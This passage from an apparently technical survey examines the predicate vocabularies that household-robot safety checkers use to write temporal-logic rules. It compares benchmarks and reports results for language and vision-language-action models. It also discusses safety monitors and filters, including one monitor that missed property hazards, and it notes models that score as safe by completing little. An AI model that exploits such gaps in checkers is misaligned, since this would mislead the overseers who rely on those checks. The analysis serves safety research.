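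The template about hot drinks needs the state HOT, which is not one of the ten. No combination of the ten can replace it, because none of them changes as a cup of tea cools from 90 °C. A rule could check whether the kettle had been on, as in the stove example, but no state on the list marks when the tea becomes safe to drink, so the rule would have to count steps or ban the tea permanently. The template that forbids opening a hot oven without mitts has a similar problem because it uses another missing state, OCCUPIED, for the mitts.

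HOT could still enter through the prompt's list of propositions, which varies with the scene. The paper's appendix gives `HOT(<LIQUID>)` as an example of a state that the checker for executed runs can process. But a program still has to supply the symbol's truth value, which requires the simulator to track the liquid's temperature.

VirtualHome's list of actions includes DRINK because the simulator models human activities. A household robot does not drink tea, so the corresponding hazard is handing someone a cup that is too hot. A rule against that would need one predicate for the temperature and another for the person.

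### What a plan leaves out

One of the paper's examples is the rule `G (OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper))`. Its terms seem harmless, and a simulator can easily evaluate each of them, but a plan alone is not enough to confirm that the robot will obey the rule.

Suppose the plan is to put the kitchen paper on the counter, which runs right up to the oven, and then switch on the oven. The rule holds if the robot's controller sets the paper down two meters from the oven, but is broken if it sets the paper down twenty centimeters away. The plan is identical in both cases because it specifies only "on the counter". The planner could add "paper not near oven" as a subgoal, but only the finished movement shows whether the robot achieved it. If the paper was beside the oven from the start, the plan may not mention it at all. *SENTINEL* gives the planner only those objects that have a safety tag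 or whose state the task changes, so it leaves out an untagged roll of paper that stays where it is.

The developers therefore check safety a second time, on runs in AI2-THOR, a household simulator that gives each object a physical position. They run each task several times, merge the runs into a tree that branches wherever the robot acted differently, and check the rules on every branch. In these runs, a lit candle counts as "close" to something flammable when it is within half a meter of it. GPT-5 produced 100 runs across 20 tasks that involved moving a lit candle, and none both succeeded and stayed safe. In one run, the controller carried the flame past a towel on a route that the plan had not specified.

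One simple fix was to put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. It helped when the object was in front of the robot but failed in most of the candle tasks, because the robot's camera often pointed elsewhere. It would also defeat any task meant to light a table.

### Safe plans and safe runs

The 2026 version of the paper reports results for newer models than the 2025 version did. Five language models took both tests, with the rules in their prompts as LTL formulas. The table gives the shares of plans and of simulated runs that broke no rule, and the share of runs that also completed the task.

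| Model | Safe plans (VirtualHome) | Safe runs (AI2-THOR) | Safe and successful runs (AI2-THOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The much lower trajectory figures in the 2025 version, 5.7% to 15.4%, now appear as the results of four older models on the 91 longest tasks. The same models were safe in 43.1% to 86.4% of runs on the 120 short tasks.

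The plans and the runs in the table come from different tasks in different simulators, so the table does not show how many safe plans go wrong during execution. The plans are for 91 household activities in VirtualHome. The runs cover 211 AI2-THOR scenes that the researchers built around hazards, and they involve distances and collisions that a plan does not contain. The researchers attribute much of the drop to the details of low-level actions and to controllers with no safety checks, and their case studies support this. In one, a robot holding a wine bottle opened an overhead cabinet and collided with it, although the plan looked fine. Still, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the drop comes from execution and how much from harder tasks and stricter rules.

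A model can also score high on safety by doing very little. Among models that received camera images, Gemma-3-27B had the highest share of safe runs, 77.3%. On the long tasks, 87.6% of its runs were safe, but it completed only 4.8% of the tasks.

In the sample cooking task, the goal is for the oven to be on with a saucepan on top, but one rule requires any oven that is on to be turned off eventually. If "eventually" means by the end of the plan, as it does for finite sequences, no plan can end in the goal state and obey the rule. Yet 87.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's plans were scored as both successful and safe, so if many tasks are like this one, the checker must apply the rule or the goal more loosely.

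### Burnt, soaked and frozen

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of everyday household activities, is a richer source of propositions. Its simulators track whether food is cooked or frozen and whether a cloth is soaked, because the activities depend on these states.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses these states to generate a vocabulary automatically. In its system, one language model chooses a robot's actions, and a second reviews finished attempts and writes LTL rules to block repeated mistakes. The 100 BEHAVIOR tasks vary too much for anyone to write out all the propositions by hand, so the researchers wrote only a small set that describes the goals, and a program adds the rest by fixed rules during exploratory runs. If the robot holds a rag, the program creates `rag_in_hand`. If the rag is soaked in the simulator, it creates `rag_is_soaked`. Other rules cover whether an object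 is burnt, cooked, stained, dusty, frozen, open, sliced or switched on, which room it is in, whether it is a source of heat or cold, how two objects are placed relative to each other, and what the robot does to objects.

This list has several words that Safety Chip lacks, but it still cannot describe a stove that is off and hot. It represents heat mainly by its effects, such as burnt cloth. The rule `G ¬cloth_is_burnt` forbids the damage, but a checker could use the rule to prevent it only by predicting that the cloth was about to burn. That prediction would depend on the temperature of the surface, for which the list has no proposition.

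The method also misses states that never come up during exploration. Missing them is reasonable when finding the propositions a task needs, but serious accidents are rare, so the states that precede them are among the least likely to appear in a few trial runs.

With the automatically generated rules, the share of completed tasks rose from 47% to 72%, which is evidence that the propositions are useful for completing tasks. We can infer little about hazards from this, since Gokhale and colleagues measured only completion on the household tasks. Their system also deletes a rule after the robot has run into it too many times. This is a sensible way to recover from a mistake when the rule is meant to stop the robot from wasting effort, but a safety rule should not expire because the robot keeps trying to break it.

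Gokhale and colleagues report that the most common cause of failure on the household tasks was a set of propositions that was not expressive enough. Their example is a task with four plates and four boxes, in which every box must end up with at least one plate. There are 24 ways to do this, and the language model had trouble writing a formula that covered them all. The existing propositions can describe the goal in four clauses, one for each box, each stating that plate 1, plate 2, plate 3 or plate 4 is inside it. A predicate such as "box is occupied" would have made a compact formula easier to find. A missing predicate for heat is a different problem, because no formula over the same propositions, however long, can state that a stove is hot.

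### What IS-Bench can check

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the BEHAVIOR family to test whether agents notice hazards that arise while they work. It has 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks in OmniGibson, a physics simulator. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate safety principles for the simulated homes, then removed those that concerned very rare events or were hard to simulate, which left 30 principles in ten categories.

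Each risk has a trigger and a condition to check. For example, switching on the stove triggers the condition that it must be off again later. About three quarters of the conditions work this way and require the agent to clean up after a risky action. The others must hold before the action. The agent must, for instance, let hot liquid cool before putting it in the refrigerator or putting a pot of it on a wooden surface.

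The simulator can check these conditions, so it must distinguish a hot pot from one that has cooled. The agent's 18 skills fit this vocabulary. They include filling a container from the tap, soaking a cloth, pouring, spreading a liquid over a surface, and waiting for something to cool or thaw. A rule that keeps hot pots off wooden counters can therefore be written in this vocabulary, at least in simulation.

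Nine of the 30 principles were too hard to state symbolically, even after the researchers had dropped hazards that were hard to simulate. They include:

- using controlled force on glass;
- keeping sharp objects away from people;
- wiping up spills on a wooden countertop and drying a wet floor;
- leaving room at the top of a pot so that it does not boil over;
- opening a window after using volatile chemicals.

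For these, Lu and colleagues only ask the agent to describe the risks before it starts, and a language model grades the answer. The simulator does not check whether the agent then handles the glass gently. Breakage, slipping and sharp objects are the three rarest risk categories in the benchmark, and the simulation includes no human activity, so it cannot represent a person walking into the path of a knife.

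GPT-4o acted much more safely when it was given the exact safety conditions that the checker tests. With a general reminder to think about safety, it completed 81.3% of the tasks but met all the safety conditions in only 33.8%. The best model on that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.5%. When GPT-4o was given the exact conditions, it completed 67.5% of the tasks safely, and the share of triggered conditions that it met rose from 61.5% to 91.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may notice more hazards without help. But the researchers could not give an agent this kind of help for the nine principles that have no formal condition.

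### A library tied to a robot's skills

The vocabularies so far come from simulators. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a robot arm can do. GPT-5.4 translates an instruction into a signal temporal logic formula, which a controller uses to plan and monitor movements.

The margin between a measured quantity and its threshold is called robustness. If a rule requires the gripper to stay at least 10 cm from a vase and it is 14 cm away, the robustness is 4 cm. A negative value means the robot has broken the rule, and its size shows by how much. Robustness lets the controller steer away before reaching the limit and gives the language model specific information for replanning.

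The language model must choose from a fixed library of predicates, and a fixed table links each goal predicate to a skill. For example, `Grasped` leads to the "pick" skill. Torshizi and colleagues considered having the model write code for new predicates, but kept the fixed table so that every predicate remains checkable. They list this restriction as a limitation because it prevents the robot from taking on entirely new kinds of tasks. A general predicate, `GoalPosition`, covers goals that the others do not, but it can only specify where something should go.

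On 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, *STeP* completed 80% without breaking a requirement. A version that used the same predicates in a cost function, without temporal logic, completed 20%, and SmolVLA, a model that maps images and instructions directly to movements, completed 14%. The requirements covered distances, forbidden regions, order, waiting and deadlines, but not heat or liquids.

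The tests on a real arm included fragile objects and a workspace shared with others. The improvement over the version without temporal logic was largest for fragile objects, at 45 percentage points. The perception system labels each object and locates its center with a depth camera, so the robot can handle a glass carefully by recognizing it as a glass, without a sensor for fragility. If the glass is cracked or full to the brim, its label and position may stay the same, so a rule about either condition cannot be written in terms of them.

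### The vocabularies side by side

The table compares what each vocabulary can express. Entries for *SENTINEL* refer to the ten object states and the tags, and entries for *IS-Bench* refer to the principles its simulator checks.

| System | Source of the predicates | Heat | Liquid | Fragility | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | The planner's list of actions | Whether an appliance is on | Only as an object with a location | No | No |
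| *SENTINEL* | Simulator metadata, PDDL files, hand-made tags | Whether an appliance is on; a template uses HOT, but it is not among the ten states | A tag, with locations; no state for wet or spilled | No state for cracked or broken | Sitting and lying |
| Gokhale and colleagues | Simulator states seen during trial runs | Burnt, cooked, frozen, source of heat or cold | Soaked, stained | No; sliced is the nearest | No |
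| Lu and colleagues | Simulator states, with principles proposed by GPT-4o | Hot and cooled, frozen and thawed | Filling, soaking and pouring; no formal check for spills | Fragile objects go on low surfaces; no check on force | No |
| Torshizi and colleagues | A robot arm's skills and geometry | No | No | Through an object's identity and limits on movement | A shared workspace |

Heat and liquid are easier to express where the simulator already models them for cooking and cleaning. Even there, the vocabulary depends on how much of the simulator's state the developers expose. Gokhale et al. and Lu et al. both use BEHAVIOR tasks, but only Lu et al. have a condition for an object that is currently hot. This advantage disappears in a real kitchen, because an ordinary camera cannot measure a pot's temperature.

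The vocabularies in use today barely represent people. Some rules protect people indirectly, such as the template that keeps sharp objects off seats, which works whether or not anyone is about to sit down. This approach does not work for a child who comes up behind the robot, because the hazard depends on where the child is, and the location of furniture does not indicate that.

### When a rule's words have no match

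People write safety rules without consulting the predicate list, so eventually someone asks for a rule about something the vocabulary lacks. The translation step still has to produce a formula.

Safety Chip picks the closest match on its list of objects, which is how "fish in fridge" became salmon in the freezer. This is reasonable in a kitchen with one fish, but if there is also a cod on the counter, the robot can satisfy the rule by putting away only the salmon. *SENTINEL*'s tags avoid this particular error because a template for food yields a rule for every food in the scene.

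Matching by similarity can be more harmful when a phrase describes a condition. Without a predicate for "hot," the instruction "keep the cloth off the hot stove" is likely to become `G ¬is_on(cloth, stove)`, which is stricter than the person intended but safe. For "don't put the cloth on the stove until it is cool," the closest available condition is that the stove is off. The resulting formula, `¬is_on(cloth, stove) U ¬is_switchedon(stove)`, is too weak because it permits the cloth as soon as the stove is switched off, while the surface is still hot.

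In *SENTINEL*'s translation test, the prompt requires exactly one formula for each English rule and allows only listed propositions. A model has no permitted way to report that a rule cannot be stated with those propositions. GPT-5.5's formulas matched the reference in 71.4% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1's in 84.5%. These scores do not distinguish errors caused by misunderstanding a rule from errors caused by missing propositions.

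Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, describe a system for driving instructions that matches propositions in an explicit step. A language model translates a route into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program checks whether every sequence of events the formula allows also obeys a given set of LTL safety rules. The check works only if the formula and the rules use the same propositions, so the researchers collect all the propositions in the rules into a library, and a language model replaces each proposition in the route with the most similar one from the library.

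In Li and colleagues' example, the model replaces `go_straight_500m` with `straight_500m`, which changes only the name. But the same route starts with a 200-meter stretch and ends with a 300-meter one, while the library contains straight stretches of only 500 meters and one kilometer. If the model replaces the route's shorter stretches with either of these, the formula describes a different route. Li and colleagues report that none of the final formulas violated the safety rules. That result applies to the formulas after the replacements, which may not describe the route the person asked for.

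The expert who reviews Safety Chip's formulas can notice that "off" has replaced "cool", but can only correct the formula with propositions from the same list. For this rule, the expert can either ban the cloth altogether or ask an engineer to add a predicate.

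## Why are heat, liquids, fragile things and bystanders hard to put into predicates?

An engineer who adds a predicate has to choose what it measures, which sensor supplies the reading, and at what point "false" becomes "true". These choices are easy for an oven door because it is nearly always either open or shut, it stays as the robot left it, and a camera can see it. Hot surfaces, liquids, fragile objects and people each lack at least one of these features.

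### Heat

Heat damage depends on how hot a surface is, what touches it and for how long. A predicate `is_hot(x)` reduces these factors to one cutoff temperature, and no single cutoff works for everything in a kitchen, because a surface at 80 °C will burn a hand but won't damage a steel pan.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, describe an add-on for robot simulators that computes the damage a robot causes. Every object starts with 100 points of health. In each time step in which its temperature T is above a limit T_hot, it loses

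Λ_hot (T − T_hot)

points, where Λ_hot sets how fast the damage builds up. A similar formula covers cold. Both numbers depend on the object, so cookware gets a high limit and a plastic toy gets a low limit and a faster rate. Suppose the limit is 100 °C and Λ_hot is 0.01. Ten steps at 150 °C then cost 5 points, and so do fifty steps at 110 °C. The statement "hotter than 100 °C" is true at all sixty steps. A rule that allowed at most ten of them in a row would be about right at 150 °C and five times too strict at 110 °C.

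A better predicate has two slots, `too_hot_for(x, y)`, because the danger depends on both the surface and what touches it. To ground it, the robot needs a thermal camera or a contact thermometer. Thermal cameras work from a distance but read shiny metal as much cooler than it is. Someone also has to set a limit for each material and decide how the predicate behaves near that limit. With a cutoff of 50 °C and a sensor error of 2 °C, a surface at 49 °C can read as hot at one step and not at the next, and a single stray reading can break a `G` rule. Engineers usually solve this with two cutoffs, so the predicate becomes true above 50 °C and false again only below 45 °C.

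Because a stove stays hot after someone switches it off, a checker that predicts `is_hot` also needs a cooling model. In the simplest model, the difference between the surface temperature and the room temperature shrinks exponentially with a time constant τ. In a room at 20 °C with τ = 15 minutes, a surface at 200 °C takes 15 × ln(180/30) ≈ 27 minutes to reach 50 °C. The checker therefore needs the surface's starting temperature and its time constant, which differs between cast iron and glass. OmniGibson, one of the two simulators Balaji and colleagues use, also simplifies heat by storing one temperature per object, so a simulated pan's handle is as hot as its base.

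### Liquids

Whether a cup spills depends on how close the water is to the rim, how far the cup tilts, and how sharply it speeds up or slows down. Let r be the cup's inner radius and d the distance from the water to the rim. Tilting the cup by θ brings the water on the low side closer to the rim by r tan θ, so it spills when tan θ > d/r. If the cup stays upright but accelerates steadily at a, the water surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s², and the cup spills when a > g·d/r.

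For a cup with a radius of 4 cm, this gives:

| Water below the rim | Spills at a tilt of | Spills at an acceleration of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 4° | 0.7 m/s² |
| 1 cm | 14° | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 cm | 51° | 12 m/s² |

Real water also sloshes, so a jerky start spills sooner than the last column suggests. A predicate `is_tilted(cup)` with a cutoff of 10° would let the fullest cup spill and would needlessly restrict the emptiest one. A better predicate would be `about_to_spill(cup)`, which combines tilt, acceleration and water level. The arm's joint sensors supply the tilt and the acceleration. The water level is harder to get, and would need a camera that can see into the cup or a force sensor in the wrist that weighs it.

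Spilled water is also hard to describe because the vocabulary treats everything as an object with a location, while a spill can be partly on the table, partly on the floor and partly under a laptop. `is_on(water, table)` is true whether the spill is a drop or a liter. Under domain closure, no proposition can mention a puddle that formed after someone wrote the object list. Balaji and colleagues avoid these problems by counting the simulated liquid particles that touch each part of an object. Damage starts when the count passes a limit, which is high for waterproof things and low for electronics. Their method needs simulated liquids, so it works in OmniGibson but not in their other simulator, RoboCasa, or on a real robot.

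### A full cup over a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to move a full cup across a table with a laptop on it. Safety Chip's vocabulary gives the same labels to a path over the laptop and a path around it, because `is_grabbed(cup)` is true throughout and the cup never rests on the laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that can distinguish the two paths. The filter takes commands from a person or a learned program and changes those that would lead somewhere unsafe before they reach the motors.

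The system first builds a 3D map of the table from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and gives each object the best-fitting name from a standard list of indoor object categories. It then asks GPT-4o about each object in turn. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers produce three constraints:

- **Spatial:** the pair (laptop, above) is unsafe. The system copies the laptop's 3D points, shifts the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth, box-like shape around both. The gripper may not enter this column. "Above" is one of 12 relations, along with "under" and "around".
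- **Behavioral:** the robot should use caution near the laptop, which means approaching the column more slowly.
- **Orientation:** the robot should not rotate the cup.

The first two constraints share some mathematics. Let h be a function of the gripper's position that is positive outside the column, zero on its surface and negative inside. The filter allows only movements for which the rate of change of h is at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the surface, h cannot decrease, so the gripper cannot enter. Farther out, α limits how fast the gripper may approach. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² normally and ¼h² for caution. At h = 0.4, caution lowers the maximum rate at which h may decrease from 0.16 to 0.04. The filter picks the allowed joint speeds closest to the commanded ones. The orientation constraint is softer and only penalizes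 turning the cup away from the angle at which the robot picked it up.

A person then steered a real arm by remote control, five times for each combination of scene and held object. The table shows the average share of time steps with a constraint violation, for five of the eight combinations. The collision filter uses the same mathematics but only prevents the arm from hitting things.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Full filter |
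|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column, like Safety Chip's 100% safety rate, arise because the researchers scored the filter against the constraints it enforces. The collision column is more informative. An arm that never touches the laptop can still spend 41.9% of its time in places where a cup of water should not be.

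The constraints come from a language model, and Brunke and colleagues tested them on a set of more than 50. When they asked GPT-4o for all the constraints at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of what it produced was correct. Asking one question at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. They adjusted the prompt until the model did well enough on their validation set, so it may miss more in unfamiliar homes. Many of the constraints it produces are still unnecessary, but they don't necessarily slow the robot down. In a small study of carrying bottles, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

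The filter represents the cup's position, but it represents the water only through the phrase "cup of water". The constraints follow from that phrase, so they are the same for a full cup and a nearly empty one, and rotation is either restricted or free. No constraint limits acceleration, so the filter doesn't stop a sharp jerk from emptying a full cup onto the table, even at a safe distance from the laptop. The method also assumes that only the robot moves things, so the map becomes out of date if somebody slides the laptop under the cup.

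### Fragile things

`is_grabbed(egg)` is true whether the gripper is holding the egg or crushing it. The missing quantity is force, and the way the robot applies the force matters as well as its size. Balaji and colleagues split each contact force into the part that points along the object's acceleration, which is large in knocks and drops, and the part at right angles to it, which is large when something squeezes or presses. They add up each kind over all contacts to get F∥ and F⊥ and compute a load

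ε = α F∥ + β F⊥.

The object loses health in proportion to how far the load ε exceeds its limit. The weights α and β can describe a paper cup, which survives a fall more easily than a squeeze. With invented values of α = 0.2, β = 1 and a limit of 5 newtons, a 10-newton knock gives a load of 2 and does no harm, while a 10-newton squeeze gives a load of 10 and damages the cup. A wine glass might need the opposite weights. A predicate such as `pressed_too_hard(x)` with a single cutoff for total force would misclassify either the knock or the squeeze, because both apply 10 newtons.

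To ground the predicate, a robot needs force sensors in its wrist or pressure pads in its fingers, and these don't register contact elsewhere, such as an elbow pushing a vase off a shelf. A plan contains no forces, so the force can't be checked before execution. A check during execution may come too late, because an egg can crack as soon as the force passes the limit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes formal guarantees for long tasks with a lot of physical contact as weak.

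Marking objects as fragile does not solve this either, because few people would think to mark a microwave. In one of Balaji and colleagues' tests, a robot opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without causing damage in only 4%.

### Bystanders

*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (Huang, Pan and Ye, 2025) describes a robot that fetches ingredients from the refrigerator while a child walks up to a hot oven. A checker with fixed LTL rules reports that the plan is safe because none of the rules mentions the child. The child may not even be on the object list, since people come and go and nobody tells the planner.

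A specification could add the predicate `is_near(child, oven)`, which the robot can ground with a camera or laser scanner and person-tracking software, but a fixed distance threshold does not work well. Suppose the robot needs one second to notice a person and stop moving. A child running toward it at 2 m/s covers two meters in that time, while an adult standing still covers none, so a one-meter threshold is too short for the child and longer than necessary for the adult. The threshold should depend on the person's speed, direction and identity, including age and frailty, which the robot can estimate from camera images much less reliably than position.

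People also move independently of the robot. The other predicates in a household vocabulary mostly change when the robot acts, so a checker can prevent a bad change by blocking the action that would cause it. But a child can violate `G ¬is_near(child, oven)` by walking up to the oven while the robot does nothing. The designer has to write a rule about the robot's response instead, such as never switching on the oven while a child is near it, and also cover the case where the oven is already hot.

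Huang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no statement with a score. A language model rates the danger of each pair of things as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the system divides the rating by the distance between them, up to a set limit. A pair rated 1 scores 0.5 at two meters and 2 at half a meter. The score reflects distance, which a predicate would discard, but the rating depends only on the type of each thing. Their example rates a baby and a kettle as highly dangerous because a kettle in use gets very hot. A cold kettle gets the same rating.

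They trained a neural network on these scores in simulated homes, half of which had people placed near hazards. Only about 1% of the pairs were dangerous. The network found 91% of those, but 71% of its warnings were wrong. In a home with 10,000 pairs, of which 100 were dangerous, it would flag about 300 pairs, and about 90 of those would be dangerous.

Huang and colleagues also tested a planner with LTL rules written by hand to cover every hazard in the test, and it detected all of them. So LTL can handle the child and the oven once someone has supplied the predicate and the rule. Their objection is that nobody can write all such rules for a real home. They are probably right, although tags for categories such as "child" and "heat source" would shorten the job considerably.

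### Hazards that need two things at once

Some things are dangerous only together. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 51 risky household tasks, one of which is mixing a disinfectant with a toilet cleaner. The disinfectant is a chlorine bleach and many toilet cleaners are acidic, so mixing them can release chlorine gas.

A rule that keeps both out of the same bucket looks easy to write:

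`G ¬(is_in(bleach, bucket) ∧ is_in(toilet_cleaner, bucket))`

In a vocabulary like Safety Chip's, `bleach` means the bottle. If the robot pours some bleach into a bucket and puts the bottle back on the shelf, `is_in(bleach, bucket)` is false even though the bucket contains bleach. The designer needs a predicate for contents, `contains(bucket, bleach)`, and an action model in which pouring bleach into the bucket makes it true. The predicate should become false only after a rinse, since an emptied bucket still has residue. The best sensor for identifying the liquid is a camera that reads the bottle's label, but it fails when somebody has refilled the bottle with something else. A gas sensor would detect the reaction only after it had started.

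The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. A home with 105 objects has 5,460 pairs and 187,460 triples, and some hazards involve three things. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks puts metal into acid near a candle, which is dangerous because the reaction can give off hydrogen. Grouping substances by chemistry helps, because one rule about bleaches and acids covers all the brands. But order can matter too. The list includes pouring acid into water as a hazard, but chemistry teachers recommend that order. Pouring water into concentrated acid is more dangerous, because the mixture can boil and spray. The proposition "acid and water are in the beaker" is true at the end either way, so a rule has to refer to the earlier steps.

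### What safety standards list

Safety engineers have been listing hazards for much longer than robot planners have. ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, and ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots in homes and public places. By mid-2026, ISO had a final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482 in the approval phase, to replace the 2014 edition.

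The contents list of the 2024 draft has 14 topics under its general safety requirements. Several, such as batteries, electromagnetic interference and the shape of the robot, concern the hardware, so a plan checker doesn't need predicates for them. Others depend on what the robot decides to do, and Safety Chip's seven predicates cover these only partly. For "instability while carrying loads", `is_grabbed` records that the robot has a load but not its weight or how the robot is moving. For "collisions" and "physical contact during human-robot interaction", `is_touched` records a touch but not its force or speed. No predicate covers "awareness of robots by humans". The predicates best cover "autonomous decisions and actions", since the checker is designed to forbid particular actions.

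A manufacturer's standard deals largely with the robot itself, so it is a rough guide to the dangers of using a stove or a bottle of bleach. Chen and colleagues used the 2014 edition and a Google DeepMind report to define seven categories of hazard for robots that handle things. For each category, the middle column below gives a rule that can be written with the seven predicates if everything the rule mentions is on the object list. The last column gives a task from the same category that the predicates cannot properly express.

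| Category | A rule that works | A task out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Food | `G ¬is_in(chocolate, dog_bowl)` | Pouring disinfectant on food |
| Property | `G ¬is_in(gold_ring, trashcan)` | None on the list |
| Electrical | `G ¬is_in(fork, power_strip)` | Pouring water on a laptop |
| Fire | `G ¬is_on(towel, candle)` | Moving food past a lit candle |
| Personal | `G ¬(is_grabbed(knife) ∧ agent_at(baby))` | Pushing a heavy tool toward a person |
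| Chemical | `G ¬is_in(antibiotic, wine_glass)` | Mixing two cleaners |
| Privacy | None | Filming a laptop screen |

Privacy is the only category that the vocabulary cannot express at all, because it has no predicate for looking at something. The vocabulary covers the other six categories well because many of their tasks amount to putting one object in or on another. The tasks it cannot express in those categories mostly involve pouring, motion or closeness.

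Some object names in the benchmark also describe conditions that predicates would have to express in a home. Its assets include a wet cloth, a damaged power cord, a live wire and hot oil, all named for conditions that can change in a real kitchen.

### Two tests from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Their benchmark pairs each unsafe task, such as handing a baby a knife, with safe tasks that need the same motion, such as handing the baby a toy. An older benchmark, SafeAgentBench, also gives household agents hazardous tasks, but Chen and colleagues point out that without such pairs, a robot can look safe because it is too clumsy to complete the unsafe task.

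Training four models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only also made them better at unsafe tasks, in tests on ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks. The best model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. In 61% of the unsafe runs it reached the point just before the harm, such as holding a fork at the socket. Many of the runs that ended harmlessly therefore did so by accident.

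On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin as the baby, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. It carried out the dangerous handover to the baby in 82% of trials. Training on an equal number of automatically generated refusals cut the unsafe average to 0.4% without reducing performance on the safe tasks. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in task pairs that look alike, such as the handovers. An alternative, a separate vision-language model that watched the robot and could halt it, caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property ones, apparently because it did not classify throwing away a ring as harmful.

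In most of these pairs the danger depends on which object goes where, so a vocabulary with the right object names could distinguish the safe task from the unsafe one. Balaji and colleagues' benchmark tests cases where names do not help. Most of its 32 simulated tasks have an easy way to finish that damages something and a more careful way that does not. They ran GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, 30 times on each of eight tasks and counted the runs that reached the goal and those that did so without damage.

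| Task | Goal reached | Goal reached without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

Over all eight tasks, the averages are 60% and 11%. For the microwave door, `is_open(microwave)` would be true at the end of every successful run, and a checker given only Safety Chip's labels would have had little chance of telling the few careful runs from the many rough ones.

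The damage figures depend on hand-set limits, and Balaji and colleagues describe their formulas as approximations. Their test on a real arm relies less on the formulas because the researchers judged visible harm. They compared two policies on placing a cereal box on a shelf of fragile items and pouring water near a laptop, with 10 trials of each task per policy. The policy trained on all runs recorded without damage feedback behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, compared with 15% for the policy trained only on recordings in which no object had lost more than 5 points of health. Twenty trials per policy is a small sample, but the large gap suggests that the formulas track real damage even if the limits are rough.

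### The case for a small vocabulary

Designers have reasons to limit a checker to seven predicates, and the table shows what adding some others would require in a home with 105 objects.

| Added predicate | New propositions | What someone has to set |
|---|---|---|
| `is_hot(x)` | 105 | One cutoff temperature |
| `too_hot_for(x, y)` | 10,920 | A limit for each material |
| `about_to_spill(x)` | 105 | The dimensions of each container |
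| `is_above(x, y)` | 10,920 | The size of the forbidden space |
| `pressed_too_hard(x)` | 105 | A limit and two weights for each object |
| `is_near(person, x)` | 105 for each person | Distances by speed and age |

For one person, these six predicates add 22,260 propositions, which nearly doubles Safety Chip's 22,365. Each new proposition can double the number of possible labels, so ten can multiply the states a planner has to search by 1,024. This growth matters less for a monitor that follows a single run, since it reads only the propositions its rules mention. Someone also has to describe how every action changes every new predicate and, for heat and people, how the predicate changes when the robot does nothing.

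Balaji and colleagues' three damage formulas also require manually setting up to ten parameters per object, or about a thousand for the whole home, which they list as a limitation.

The stronger reason is that these predicates are hard to read reliably. Yang and colleagues assumed perfect truth values, which was reasonable for seven predicates in a simulator but would be much harder to defend for `too_hot_for`. Readings can be falsely positive or falsely negative. If a robot checks ten times a second whether a person is near, and one reading in a thousand is falsely positive, it will stop about 36 times an hour when no one is there. Owners tend to switch off a robot like that or disable the check.

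Even a proof about a single relation depends on sensor data. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that their safety layer keeps a robot's hand from colliding with an obstacle. The proof assumes that a vision-language model has picked out the right obstacle and that the camera data cover all of it. It does not apply to the rest of the arm, or to any harm other than a collision.

A small vocabulary is also easier to review. Yang and colleagues did not try to meet IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard for industrial control systems, but they wanted their approach to be compatible with it, so they had experts verify each formula. A reviewer can see what `is_open(fridge)` means, but in `G ¬(too_hot_for(x, y) ∧ is_on(y, x))` the difficult decisions are inside the classifier for `too_hot_for`, which the reviewer of the formula does not see.

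These are good reasons not to add a predicate that no sensor can support, since a rule built on it would give no real protection. They are weaker reasons for keeping only Safety Chip's seven predicates, which are based on the robot's actions rather than on possible injuries. Some predicates are also much easier to add than others. `is_above` needs little more than the 3D positions that many robots already compute, and a rule using it would have kept the cup away from the laptop. `pressed_too_hard` needs new hardware and a limit for every object in the house.

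## Can a checker forbid whatever it cannot describe?

Adding a predicate for every hazard takes a lot of work, and some predicates need sensors that household robots lack. A more conservative approach is to leave the vocabulary as it is and forbid whatever nobody has declared safe. Engineers can do this by listing the objects and actions a robot may use, or by penalizing the robot for changing its surroundings.

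### Permitting only what is on a list

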